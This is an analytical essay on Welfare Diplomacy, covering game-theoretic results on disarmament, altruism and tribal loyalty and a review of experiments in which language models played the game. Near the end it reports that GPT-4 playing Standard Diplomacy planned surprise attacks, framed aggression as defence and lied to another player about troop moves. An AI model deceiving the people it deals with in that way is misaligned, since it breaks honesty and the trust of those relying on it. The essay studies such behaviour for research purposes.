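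C, D and E have lost nothing so far and may stay out. They could also build three units and march into centres that A and B have left undefended. If A and B each keep a unit on guard, they lose a point a year, which is all that the stolen centre earns. They therefore gain from the plot only if C, D and E don't intervene. The theorem covers five players against one, so it doesn't guarantee that three can deter two. It also doesn't show whether A and B could trust each other afterwards, because only five players would be left and the proof needs six.

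The year in which the players disarm affects what a conspiracy can gain. If they disarm in year 9, no group of any size can profit from a raid afterwards, because each unit a conspirator keeps loses its owner a point that winter and can capture at most one centre before the last winter. But while the players are still armed, A can support B's attack on C's neutral centre, and together they can win two against one where neither could win alone. If they do this in the last fall, B finishes with three centres and A gains nothing, because B has no time left to repay the favour. In earlier years they could take turns, if the other players let them.

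Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibrium ignores coalitions and unrealistically assumes that players know one another's strategies. They expect their comparison with Standard Diplomacy to hold under other definitions of equilibrium. They may well be right, because the prize in Standard Diplomacy is fixed, so the players cannot all gain under any definition. But this claim is weaker than saying that a disarmament pact would hold against pairs of allies.

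### What a known last year does

Welfare Diplomacy ends after a fixed number of years, and there is a well-known argument that cooperation cannot survive a known ending. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate. With one set of payoffs from *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998), both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −3 and the other gets 5. In the last round neither cooperates, whatever happened before. Cooperating in the round before therefore earns no later reward, so neither cooperates then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

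The argument works only if a single round has just one equilibrium. If there are several, players can agree to finish with a good one and threaten to finish with a bad one instead. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium comes as close as one likes to any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to. The most important condition is that each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round.

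The farming game with harvest scoring meets this condition, because all three players get 5 if everyone farms and 2 if everyone raids, and both are equilibria. Suppose they play two rounds. A and B announce that they will raid in the first round while C farms, which gives them 8 each and leaves C with 1. If C goes along with this, everyone will farm in the second round, but if C raids too, everyone will raid again. C gets 1 + 5 = 6 by submitting and 2 + 2 = 4 by resisting, so it submits. The same kind of threat could protect a peaceful arrangement, but here it supports extortion. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in a game with a known end, but cooperation is only one of the many outcomes it allows.

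Ten years might also be too short. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the start if the players can build up influence over one another in stages. In Smith's example, only the third of three players has two. The others can steer the third player by promising a good ending, which lets them steer the second player, and then the first. But threats work on the second player only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and on the first only if it lasts at least 19. Players who can't be influenced through such a chain get their single-round equilibrium payoff, however long the game.

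None of these theorems applies directly to Welfare Diplomacy, because it isn't a repeated game. A captured centre stays captured, so each year starts from a different position. But one idea from Benoît and Krishna's later paper carries over, which is that a game's length matters less than whether its final stretch has several equilibria, some bad enough to serve as threats.

The toy board barely passes this test. Players have no threat to make in the last winter, since everyone does best to disband everything, but they do have one a year earlier. Suppose all players are disarmed with two centres each when they reach the winter of year 9. If nobody builds, each scores 2 that winter and 2 in the last, for a total of 4. If C builds a unit and takes A's neutral centre, C scores 1 and then 3, which is also 4, while A scores 2 and then 1. A cannot do better by building a unit of its own, because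 the unit would lower its score by one point to save one point. Both endings are equilibria, so the others can credibly threaten A with the second. However, A would lose only one point, and C would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

In the farming game, the punishment has a different weakness. If C resists in the first round, A and B are supposed to raid in the second, but by then all three would prefer to farm. If they can talk first, they will probably agree to do so, and if C expects this, the threat no longer deters C. Benoit and Krishna (1993) found in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that as games get longer, the set of average payoffs from equilibria that survive renegotiation shrinks to a single point or to a connected stretch of the Pareto-efficient outcomes. Diplomacy players negotiate before every spring and fall turn, so a punishment that also hurts the punishers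 is unlikely to deter anyone for long. C's raid on A is less exposed to this problem, since C would gain nothing by calling it off.

### A centre that two players want

So far every player has had its own neutral centre, so there has been no dispute over who gets which. For Theorem 2, Mukobi and colleagues add a seventh player to the six-player board but no seventh neutral centre. Two players, *i* and *j*, now have homes next to the same neutral centre.

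Suppose everyone disarms in the first winter. If *i* stays at home and lets *j* have the centre, *i* earns one point a year and *j* earns two, so they finish a ten-year game with 10 and 20. If *j* gives way instead, the totals are reversed. Theorem 2 states that both arrangements are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria (the proof again excludes three-year games). The seven players earn 130 points in total either way, so they can't choose between the arrangements on the basis of efficiency or total score.

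If *i* and *j* both try to enter the centre every turn, neither gets in. Each then has one centre and one unit and scores nothing, except one point if it disbands in the last winter. Even the player who gives way does far better than that, but each has a reason to hold out and hope the other gives way first.

They could also share the centre, for example with *j* holding it for the first five years and *i* then taking it over. To do so, *i* would have to build a unit in the winter of year 5, which lowers its score by one point, and occupy the centre the following year. The totals would be 14 for *i* and 15 for *j*. Their sum is one point lower than with 10 and 20, but the product rises from 200 to 210, so the compromise has the higher Nash welfare. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, and it would take some trust on both sides. *j* has to believe that the new unit will stop at the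 shared centre, and *i* has to believe for half the game that *j* will let it in.

### From the toy board to the map of Europe

Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game has equilibria of the same kind, but they have not proved it. Several features that help sustain peace on the toy board are missing from the full game's map.

The most important difference is probably the distance between homes. A player who rearms on the toy board cannot reach another player's home within a year, so the victim can always build. On the map, Venice, an Italian home centre, borders Trieste, an Austrian one. Each power on the map also has three home centres, or four in Russia's case, and can go from no units to three in one winter. It gives up three points but can capture three centres the following year. Its victim also has several home centres and will usually keep at least one, but help may arrive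 late. Any player on the toy board can send a new unit into any neutral centre within a year, whereas a Turkish army would need several years to do much for England.

The Diplomacy players on the forums, who did not expect a lasting pact among all seven powers, also doubted that giving up all one's units would be an effective strategy. They thought the rules slightly favoured defence. They also thought longer games would leave more time for fighting before players settled down to collect points, but would strengthen mid-game alliances. They expected England, France, Russia and Turkey to benefit most from the new rules and Austria and Germany to suffer. All positions on the toy board of Theorem 1 are alike, so the theorem cannot show whether a pact would hold when some members are much more exposed than others.

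Their objection about stalemate lines is stronger than it first appears. The toy board has only a weak version, in which one unit guards two centres and earns its owner a point a year. On the map, a line could cover far more. Suppose a power conquered twelve centres and could hold them with five units. It would earn seven points every winter without trusting anyone, compared with five for a typical power in a general peace. Not every power could do this, and the conquest would take years in which it earned little. But a power that could do it quickly would do worse by disarming with the others, and the proofs don't rule this out.

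The forum players had learned their habits in a game that punishes trust, and Mukobi and colleagues had offered small prizes for insightful answers, which may have encouraged clever objections. Still, the predictions don't conflict much with Theorem 1. On the toy board, disarming in year 9 or year 10 is also an equilibrium, worth 12 or 11 points instead of 20. The theorem shows that early disarmament can last if everyone expects it to, but the forum players doubted that seven people would ever come to expect it.

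The arithmetic gives some support to their expectation of betrayal in the last years. An attacker loses nothing by raiding a disarmed neighbour in the last year, so a slight wish to finish ahead would be enough to prompt a raid, though slight concern for the neighbour's score would also be enough to prevent it.

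## Players who count everyone's welfare in their own score

Slight concern for a disarmed neighbour's score is enough to prevent a raid in the last year of Welfare Diplomacy, but with two years left the raid earns the attacker a point, so the concern has to be stronger. One way to work out how much stronger is to add a share of the group's total to each player's payoff. If *uᵢ* is player *i*'s own payoff and *W* is the sum of all payoffs, the player now maximises

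*uᵢ* + α*W*

where α is zero or more. As before, this changes nothing if the total is fixed.

The size of α is hard to interpret, because *W* already includes the player's own payoff. The player counts its own payoff 1 + α times and everyone else's α times. Dividing by 1 + α leaves its preferences as they were and gives

*uᵢ* + β(*W* − *uᵢ*) = (1 − β)*uᵢ* + β*W*, where β = α/(1 + α)

So β is how much a player values another player's point relative to its own. At α = 1, a player values another's point half as much as its own. Many papers use the right-hand side, a weighted average of own and social payoff. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proved that this version, their own and two others are equivalent up to scale, as long as no player values others above itself.

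### How much concern is enough

The *selfishness level* of a game, as Apt and Schäfer define it, is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 2 + 4α and defecting is worth 3 + 3α. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

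2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α, or α ≥ 1

The threshold is the deviator's gain divided by the group's loss, which here is 1/1. If several deviations are tempting, the threshold is the largest of their ratios.

The raid with two years left has the same ratio, since the attacker gains one point and the group loses one. If the attacker keeps its unit for a second year and takes another centre, it still gains one point but the group loses two, so a lower α of 1/2 is enough to prevent this more wasteful attack.

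In a public-goods game, players put coins into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally. With seven players and a multiplier of 2, each coin returns 2/7 of a coin to the player who gave it. Keeping the coin gains that player 5/7 of a coin and costs the group one coin, so the selfishness level is 5/7, or about 0.71. The level rises towards 1 as the group grows, because each contributor gets back less. In Apt and Schäfer's many-player prisoner's dilemma, the level falls as the group grows, because each cooperator benefits every other player and so one defection does more damage.

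Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In one model of a shared resource, each player takes a fraction of it, and every unit taken is worth less as total use rises. The group does best when the players together use exactly half. Taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total, but the player who does it gains in proportion to the excess, so no finite α makes the exact optimum an equilibrium. A finite α can still bring the group close to it. With seven players taking equal shares, the equilibrium yields 44% of the highest possible total at α = 0 and 93% at α = 1.

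The measure is uninformative for constant-sum games. Every outcome has the highest possible total, so the level is 0 if the game has an equilibrium and infinite if it has none. It is infinite for matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the players may randomise, the game has an equilibrium and the level drops to 0, though the players are no more willing to cooperate.

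### The best and the worst equilibrium

The selfishness level concerns only whether some equilibrium is optimal, so players might still end up in a different one. The *price of anarchy* is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, and the *price of stability* is the same total divided by the total in the best equilibrium. When lower totals are better, the fractions are inverted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and larger ratios are worse.

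In the farming game with harvest scoring, the highest total is 17, reached when A and B raid C while C farms. The best equilibrium, universal farming, yields 15, and the worst, universal raiding, yields 6, so the price of stability is 17/15, about 1.1, and the price of anarchy is 17/6, about 2.8. Now suppose each player adds α times the total to their own score. When A and B raid, C gets 1 by farming and 2 by raiding back, but raiding back cuts the total from 17 to 6. Once α reaches 1/11, C is willing to keep farming. Above 1/11, universal raiding is no longer an equilibrium, because any player would switch to farming, giving up 1 unit to raise the total by 11.

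Both prices have improved, to 17/15 and 1. But in the new equilibrium, two players ally against the third, who consents. Nash welfare would rank universal farming higher, but Apt and Schäfer measure welfare only by sums and leave other measures for later work.

A welfare term can also worsen the total at the worst equilibrium. In a *linear congestion game*, players choose routes through a network, and the delay on each road rises in a straight line with the number of players using it. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives the exact price of stability for players who all care equally about others. Ioannis Caragiannis and four co-authors had found the price of anarchy in 2010. The table shows both prices for the worst game in the class.

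| Weight on others (β) | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/2 | 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bilò calls players in the last row half selfish and half altruistic, because they care about everybody's delay as much as their own. As players go from selfish to half altruistic, the best equilibrium becomes optimal but the worst one gets worse.

An example in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows why. Three drivers share three slow roads and three fast ones. A slow road takes two minutes per car on it, and a fast road takes one. Each driver can take a short route or a long one. The short route uses one slow road and one fast road, neither of which is on another driver's short route. The long route uses the other two slow roads and a different fast road. If all three take their short routes,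 each trip lasts 3 minutes. If all three take their long routes, each slow road carries two cars and each trip lasts 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

Suppose all three cars are taking the long route and one driver considers switching. That car would be the third on a slow road and the second on a fast one, so its trip would take 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. The driver would save a minute, but the other two would lose a minute between them. A selfish driver would switch, but one who cares equally about everyone has no reason to, because the total driving time wouldn't change. So all three may keep taking 9 minutes when they could take 3.

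At β = 1, all players want the lowest total delay. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, but so is any outcome that no single player can improve alone. Selfish players sometimes escape a bad outcome because they ignore the harm their moves cause others.

When players share the cost of a facility, the harm from valuing each other's welfare has no upper limit. Suppose two players rent a hall for 3 coins when another is available for 1. A selfish player would leave to pay 1 coin instead of 1.5, and the other would follow, so each would pay 0.5. A player who values the other's coins at least a third as much as its own would stay, to avoid leaving the other with the whole rent. For *n* players, Chen and colleagues put the price of anarchy at *n*/(1 − β), which grows without limit as β approaches 1.

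In other classes of games, concern for others does no harm. Chen and colleagues found that the price of anarchy stays at 2 in *valid utility games*, however altruistic the players are. An example is a game of placing facilities where each addition contributes less than the one before. In linear congestion games where every player picks one resource from the same list and nobody randomises, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as players become more altruistic.

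Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, explain part of the difference. They consider games in which each player's own loss equals the loss its presence adds to the group. The rest of the group's loss does not depend on what that player does, so caring about it does not change the player's choices. The drivers in the example bear only their own delay, not the delay they cause others, so altruism can change their behaviour, for better or worse.

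Other results cover populations so large that no individual matters much. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) shows that altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of how many people choose each strategy. With a convex curve, welfare can dip in the middle, so a few people changing makes things worse even though everyone changing would make them better. If the curve is concave, altruists can only help. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) study networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, and look for conditions that guarantee altruists reduce congestion when they share the roads with selfish drivers.

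### Players who care only about their own group

An alliance is closer to a group whose members care only about one another. Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) model this in *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* by dividing the players into fixed tribes and having each player maximise their tribe's total welfare. They compare the worst equilibrium with the best outcome for all players combined.

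In a four-player version of one of their examples, A and B form one tribe, and C and D form the other. Each player joins one of two clubs and benefits only from friends in the same club. Friendships within a tribe (A–B and C–D) are worth 1 to each friend, and the two friendships across tribes (A–C and B–D) are worth 2. If all four join the same club, each gets 3 and the total is 12. If each tribe has its own club, each player gets 1 and the total is 4.

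Suppose the tribes are in separate clubs. A selfish A would cross over, gaining 2 and losing 1. An A who cared about everyone would also cross over, since A and C would gain a total of 4 while A and B would lose a total of 2. But if A counts only itself and B, it stays, because crossing over would gain its tribe 2 and lose it 2. The same is true of the other three players, so everyone gets a third of what they could have.

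Han and colleagues prove that this is the worst that can happen with two clubs, and they find the same pattern in other games.

| Game | Selfish | Caring equally about everyone | Tribal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining one of two clubs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dividing effort among relationships, additive rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dividing effort among relationships, convex rewards | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Choosing routes, linear delays | 5/2 | 3 | 4 |

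In the second game, for example, a player can put its effort into a relationship with an ally that gives each of them 1, or one with an outsider that gives each of them 2. Its tribe gets 2 either way, so it has no reason to prefer the outsider. If it chooses the ally, the group as a whole gets half of what it could. Letting the tribe's members coordinate their choices would not help. Bilò shows that the price of anarchy can reach 17/3 in congestion games with looser ties, where players care about any others they like, though never more than about themselves.

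The plot against F on the toy board shows how loyalty within a group could harm outsiders in Welfare Diplomacy. In a ten-year game, A and B gain 8 points each if nobody interferes and F loses 18, so the group's total drops only from 120 to 118. If A and B cared about everyone, they would give up the plot only if α were at least 4, which means valuing a stranger's point at least 80% as much as their own. If they care only about each other, the plot earns their tribe 16 points. They also have no reason to betray each other afterwards, since a centre that A took from B would add nothing to the tribe's score. Selfish conspirators would have to worry about such a betrayal, and their distrust might have protected F.

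The model leaves out much of what makes alliances interesting, since no member can leave a tribe or turn on it. The results also concern the worst equilibrium rather than the likely one, and Han and colleagues suspect that in some games tribal loyalty creates new equilibria that are no worse than the selfish ones. Still, their proofs are a good reason not to assume that loyalty between allies is a step towards everyone's welfare.

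### Making good outcomes possible and ruling out bad ones

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A gives the highest total payoff and is an equilibrium without any welfare term, so the selfishness level is 0. But Apt and Schäfer point out that both choosing B is also an equilibrium for every welfare weight α, because neither player can raise anyone's payoff by changing alone.

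The six-player toy board also has a selfishness level of 0 in a ten-year game, because everyone disarming in year 1 is already an equilibrium with the highest possible total. The measure doesn't reflect the poorer equilibrium in which everyone waits until year 10. A welfare term can remove that equilibrium, but only by making some player willing to be plundered. A player who disarms alone in year 1 finishes with 2 points instead of 11, while the group's total rises by 9, so any α above 1 makes the sacrifice worthwhile for that player.

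A designer who wants to rule out bad outcomes needs a stricter test. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of its own payoff each player can keep while cooperating is still the best choice whatever the others do. Their players don't need to care about anyone, because they agree in advance to hand over part of what they earn. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each has to give the other slightly more than a third. This is the same threshold as before, because a player who trades a third of its payoff for a third of the other's gives its own payoff twice the weight. In games with several equilibria, however, players may have to transfer much more to pass the stricter test.

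Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated this share for games played over many moves. They trained small neural networks in three environments from Melting Pot. In one, apples grow back more slowly as players pick them, and not at all once a patch is bare. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches.

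The researchers then kept training the agents while increasing the share of its reward that each gave to the others. In one of the seven-agent environments, the total reward averaged 208 when each agent kept 46% of its own reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. At 29%, an agent gives each other agent's reward about 40% of the weight it gives its own. Because the agents started out selfish, the experiment tested both whether they would move away from a bad outcome and whether a good one was stable. It used one learning method and five training runs per setting, so the thresholds are estimates for those learners, not proven properties of the games.

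### Games with turns and talk

The conversion between α and β and the argument about fixed totals carry over easily to sequential games, because both concern only the final scores. Apt and Schäfer work through one sequential game, the centipede, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. If neither ever stops, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 5. But in the last round the second player can stop and get 6, leaving the first with 4. Reasoning back from there, the first player stops at once, and they get 1 and 0. With a welfare term, the second player scores 5 + 11α by continuing in the last round and 6 + 10α by stopping. At α = 1, continuing throughout is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

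Unlike in the centipede, peace in Welfare Diplomacy depends partly on threats, and concern for others can weaken them. Suppose player A rearms on the toy board in year 8 and captures B's neutral centre. B can retake it with no net loss to its own score, but the unit it builds lowers the group's total by one, so B would rather let A keep the centre if α is even slightly above zero. C faces the same choice when deciding whether to seize a centre from A. If nobody retaliates, A attacks unless α is at least 1, as in the raid with two years left. When α is between 0 and 1, the players therefore care enough about one another not to retaliate, but not enough to refrain from attacking. Early disarmament is still a Nash equilibrium at these values, but the threat of retaliation that supports it is no longer credible.

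The figures for the price of anarchy don't apply to Diplomacy either, because they hold for particular classes of games, such as congestion games, and the proofs leave out negotiation between moves. Negotiation would probably solve the three drivers' problem, since they all want the same thing and need only agree to switch together. It would help less when a tribe gains at an outsider's expense, since the tribe's members could use the talks to plan the attack.

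## The same language models under the win rule and the welfare rule

Mukobi and colleagues presented Welfare Diplomacy at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and reported how language models played it. They also had models play Standard Diplomacy with the same set-up, which makes theirs the first controlled comparison of the win rule and the welfare rule. The models are long superseded, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems would play. The experiment's design matters more than the scores, because later researchers copied the prompt almost word for word.

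### What the models saw and wrote

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 and the smaller Claude Instant 1.2 from Anthropic, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from Meta. One version of GPT-4 was the base model, trained only to continue text. The other, called "GPT-4" below, was also trained with human feedback to behave as an assistant. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models on Diplomacy, so the models relied only on their general training and the prompt.

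In self-play, one model filled all seven seats. Except when the researchers varied these settings, a game lasted ten in-game years, players had three rounds of messages each turn, and each condition had five games. This sample is small because the prompts in most games added up to more than three million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers could not afford more games.

The first part of the prompt gives the model a country, explains the rules of Welfare Diplomacy and sets out a format for answers. It also includes advice that a country needs enough military power to enforce agreements and defend itself and its allies, but might do well to disband some units if it has strong peaceful alliances. The second part lists who currently owns each supply centre, where each unit is and where it can go, every player's points, the orders from the last three turns and the messages this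 player has sent or received. Summaries of under 150 words replace the messages from earlier turns.

In every message round, the model answers with up to 500 words of private reasoning, a list of orders and any messages. Only the orders from the last round count. The researchers ask for realistic reasoning and for messages without "useless platitudes". The request to avoid platitudes had little visible effect. In one example from autumn 1903, all fourteen messages that Germany had sent or received by the second round mentioned peace or peaceful cooperation, and most also mentioned welfare.

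### How much welfare the players reached

The main measure is root Nash welfare, which the researchers calculate from each player's Welfare Points per year. The ceiling comes from the programmed players who share out the neutral centres and disarm in the first year. With five points a winter for six powers and four for Italy, their root Nash welfare is

(5⁶ × 4)^(1/7) = 62,500^(1/7) ≈ 4.84

points a year. The figure is the same for a game of any length, because these players reach their full income in the first winter.

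GPT-4 had the highest welfare of the six models but fell short of the ceiling. Claude 2.0 also did better than players who chose actions at random. Several others did about as well as random play or worse, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. The larger models tended to beat the smaller ones, but Mukobi and colleagues had designed the prompt using GPT-4, which may have given GPT-4 an advantage.

Players can score below random play without fighting. Random players earn some points because they occasionally disband units by accident. A player who keeps a unit for every centre earns nothing, however peaceful it is, and one such player lowers the whole group's Nash welfare. Llama 2, for example, took no neutral centres and then alternated between disbanding many units and building many.

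The weaker models could also follow the instructions. Mukobi and colleagues measured proficiency by averaging the share of answers that their software could read, the share of orders that were legal, and the share of centres that had an owner. Most models scored high, and the smaller ones did about as well as the larger ones.

All the models left some neutral centres unclaimed. In the example from 1903, the seven powers had 26 Welfare Points between them after two winters, compared with the 68 that the programmed players would have had. Their root Nash welfare was about 1.6 points a year. They had already cut their forces to twelve units, even though six neutral centres still had no owner.

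Two of these were Spain and Portugal. France had an army in Marseilles, next to Spain, and a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic Ocean, next to both. Nobody else had a unit close enough to interfere. If France had moved in that autumn, it would have earned two extra points in each of the eight remaining winters without building anything. It told the others that its army would stay in Marseilles and its fleet would sail to the North Atlantic, away from both centres, and assured them that this was not an aggressive move. The other players mostly promised to hold their units. This was peaceful, but it wasn't good play under any of the scoring rules, since nobody would have lost a point if France had taken the two centres.

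### More messages and different prompts

Welfare was significantly lower when players could not send messages, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. The proficiency score hardly changed and, if anything, was slightly higher with fewer messages, perhaps because the models had less text to confuse them. Mukobi and colleagues take this as a sign that talking helps players cooperate, not just play better in general.

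That is probably right, but a player with three rounds to talk also has three chances to think about the turn, because the model writes new reasoning and new orders in every round. To separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking, one could let players reason and revise their orders three times without sending messages.

The researchers also tried eleven changes to the prompt, such as leaving out the private reasoning, the example orders, the summaries of old messages or the advice on balancing military power against points. To save money, they used Claude Instant 1.2, the weakest model. Some changes raised its welfare, possibly because a shorter prompt confused it less, but never to the level of random play. Others led to more conflict or considerably lower proficiency. When the researchers tried some of the changes on larger models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, welfare stayed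 the same or fell. It remains unclear why GPT-4 was so much more successful.

### Fewer captures and friendlier messages

Mukobi and colleagues counted how many supply centres players captured from one another under each scoring rule, in games of various lengths. Players captured far more under the win rule than under the welfare rule. GPT-4's proficiency was about the same under both, so the difference doesn't seem to come from confusion about unfamiliar rules.

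The researchers also read the messages and private reasoning from five games that GPT-4 played under the welfare rule. The games were much alike. On the first turn, players offered their neighbours non-aggression pacts. They collected some neutral centres, soon began disbanding their units and did not rearm. They very rarely tried to enter a province that another player occupied. In their reasoning they did not consider attacking anyone, and they did not propose alliances against a third player.

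The models also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria told Turkey that it planned to move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria immediately let Turkey have it. A player out for its own score might have asked for something in return. Conceding so quickly avoids the damaging deadlock that worried the game's designers, but it also means these games hardly tested the models' ability to bargain.

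In the first winter of one game, France disbanded its fleet in Brest, reasoning that this would earn points and signal its commitment to peace. Some players hesitated to disarm. Russia, for example, kept all its units in one first winter because it had neighbours on every side. But in each of the five games, all seven players eventually began to disband. By the winter of 1904 in one game, England reasoned that the balance of power was stable and that it needn't build anything. It did not consider whether it could profit from its neighbours' weakness, or what it would do if one of them rearmed.

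Under the win rule, GPT-4 reasoned about threats and allies from the first turn. As Italy, it planned to befriend Austria and prepare to face France. As England, it received rival offers from France and Germany and decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack. Players openly told each other about plans to attack a third player, and supported their allies' moves into occupied provinces.

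They also described every aggressive move as defensive. In the autumn of 1902, Germany told France that its intentions were peaceful, but that the French fleet in Brest was a threat and a German army would move in to ensure security. Brest is a French home port, and France starts the game with a fleet there. Germany took Brest that turn with help from an English fleet.

The clearest lie came in the spring of 1903. Austria had an army in Galicia, which borders Russian territory, and Russia asked for Galicia to become a demilitarised zone. Austria replied that it would move the army to Ukraine, leaving Galicia empty as Russia had proposed. It did order the army to Ukraine, but it also sent another from Vienna to Galicia. Oddly, the move Austria had disclosed was the more aggressive of the two. Ukraine borders three Russian supply centres, though it is not one itself, as Mukobi and colleagues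 mistakenly say.

### Rule, wording and disposition

The two sets of players differed in more than the scoring rule. Mukobi and colleagues' published code shows that they made the win-rule prompt by removing the section about Welfare Diplomacy without replacing it. They told the model that it was an expert playing Diplomacy and how many years were left, but not that the first player to reach 18 centres wins, and they gave it no other goal. The model had to infer the aim of the game from its training data, which probably contains many stories about betrayal in Diplomacy.

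Under the welfare rule, the prompt contained a goal, an instruction not to compete for the highest score, and advice that disbanding units can be worthwhile. It also defined Welfare Points as how much a power "has invested in the welfare of its citizens". An assistant that has learned to be helpful and harmless might favour citizens' welfare regardless of what the points were worth. The players picked up the prompt's wording, and in the example game Austria announced that it was disbanding a unit for the sake of its citizens.

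Mukobi and colleagues tested whether the name of the points affects how the models play. In one of their eleven changes to the prompt, they renamed the game Oppression Diplomacy and awarded Oppression Points, which represent how much a power has invested in "oppressing and controlling its citizens". The rules for earning points stayed the same, so the new name should make no difference if the models cared only about points. However, the researchers charted the result only for Claude Instant 1.2, which reached very little welfare under either name, and they do not specify which of the changes they also tried on GPT-4. The test also replaces a pleasant word with an unpleasant one, so even a clear difference would not show how players behave when the points have a neutral name.

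Even with identical wording, captures would probably fall under the welfare rule because players need units to capture centres, and the rule rewards players for removing units. Under the win rule, they cannot disband a unit that they have a centre to support. Captures could therefore fall even if players were no less willing to attack. One could correct for this by counting captures per unit on the board, or how often a player with a unit next to a neighbour's undefended centre declined to take it.

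Captures are also a poor measure of betrayal. Germany's attack on Brest counts as a capture, but Germany had announced it in advance and so, at least in the messages about Brest, did not break a promise by Wongkamjan and colleagues' definition. Austria's lie about Galicia did break a promise by that definition, but it does not count as a capture because neither Galicia nor Ukraine is a supply centre. Testing whether the scoring rule changes how often players betray one another would require comparing promises with orders in every game. Mukobi and colleagues did not do this, and they leave the systematic study of messages and reasoning to later work.

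Even under the win rule, GPT-4 fought very little compared with people, at least in the small number of games that the researchers read. This could distort the comparison in either direction. If the model rarely attacks anyone, captures can't fall much under the welfare rule, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is. But the model might also exaggerate the effect by no longer fighting at all once peace seems acceptable, while a more aggressive player would look for ways to exploit the new rule.

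The games give some reason to think that GPT-4's temperament mattered a great deal. All six models played under the same welfare rule with much the same prompt, yet their results ranged from the best to worse than random, so the rule alone does not produce high welfare. GPT-4's players also kept the peace without any of the threats that support it on the toy board. They did not plan to punish anyone, and when Mukobi and colleagues put an attacker in one of the seats, its attacks were profitable. A player trying only to maximize its own points would therefore have attacked.

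The welfare rule clearly led players to disband units, since this earned points and players gave that reason in private. It is much less clear whether the rule also made them unwilling to attack their disarmed neighbours, because GPT-4 may already have been unwilling to do so.

### A control that would separate them

A better experiment would vary the rule and the wording independently. Both versions of the prompt would state the full rules and the player's goal, set the same number of years, and give either the same strategic advice or none. The table shows how much of this design the 2023 experiment covered.

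| | Neutral wording | Wording about citizens' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Win rule | Covered in part, since the prompt did not state the rule | Missing |
| Welfare rule | Missing; the closest version is Oppression Points | Covered |

The prompt for the missing version of the win rule could state that supply centres represent investment in citizens' welfare and that the first power to hold 18 of them wins. If players captured fewer centres under the welfare rule than under this version, the scoring rule would be responsible. The wording would be responsible if they captured fewer under either rule whenever the prompt mentioned citizens.

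Researchers would then need to repeat the whole experiment with models of different temperaments. They could compare the two versions of GPT-4 that Mukobi and colleagues used, the base model and the one trained to behave as an assistant, but the base model may have played too erratically. Another option is to tell some players in the prompt that they care only about their own score.

A more direct test would change the payoffs but keep all the wording about welfare. For example, points from the final winter could count double, making a last-year raid on a disarmed neighbour profitable. Players who follow the scoring rule should then attack more often that year, while players who are peaceable by temperament should behave as before.

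The win-rule half of such an experiment is easier to run than it was in 2023. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, presents software that lets any language model play Standard Diplomacy with messages, without fine-tuning.

### Welfare Diplomacy as one game among six

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later used Welfare Diplomacy for a different purpose, including it in a test of strategic decision-making alongside StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Stratego and Werewolf, a party game about finding hidden enemies. Six models each played ten matches per scenario against either a game's built-in programs or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the 2023 experiment, models had played only against copies of themselves.

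Tang and colleagues combine their measures from Diplomacy with those from other games into scores for general abilities, and do not report separate results for Diplomacy. The table gives the three scores that include Diplomacy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Strategic planning | Social reasoning | Team collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 83.3 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 60.2 | 22.5 |
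| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.9 | 68.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.9 | 74.3 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5 | 40.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

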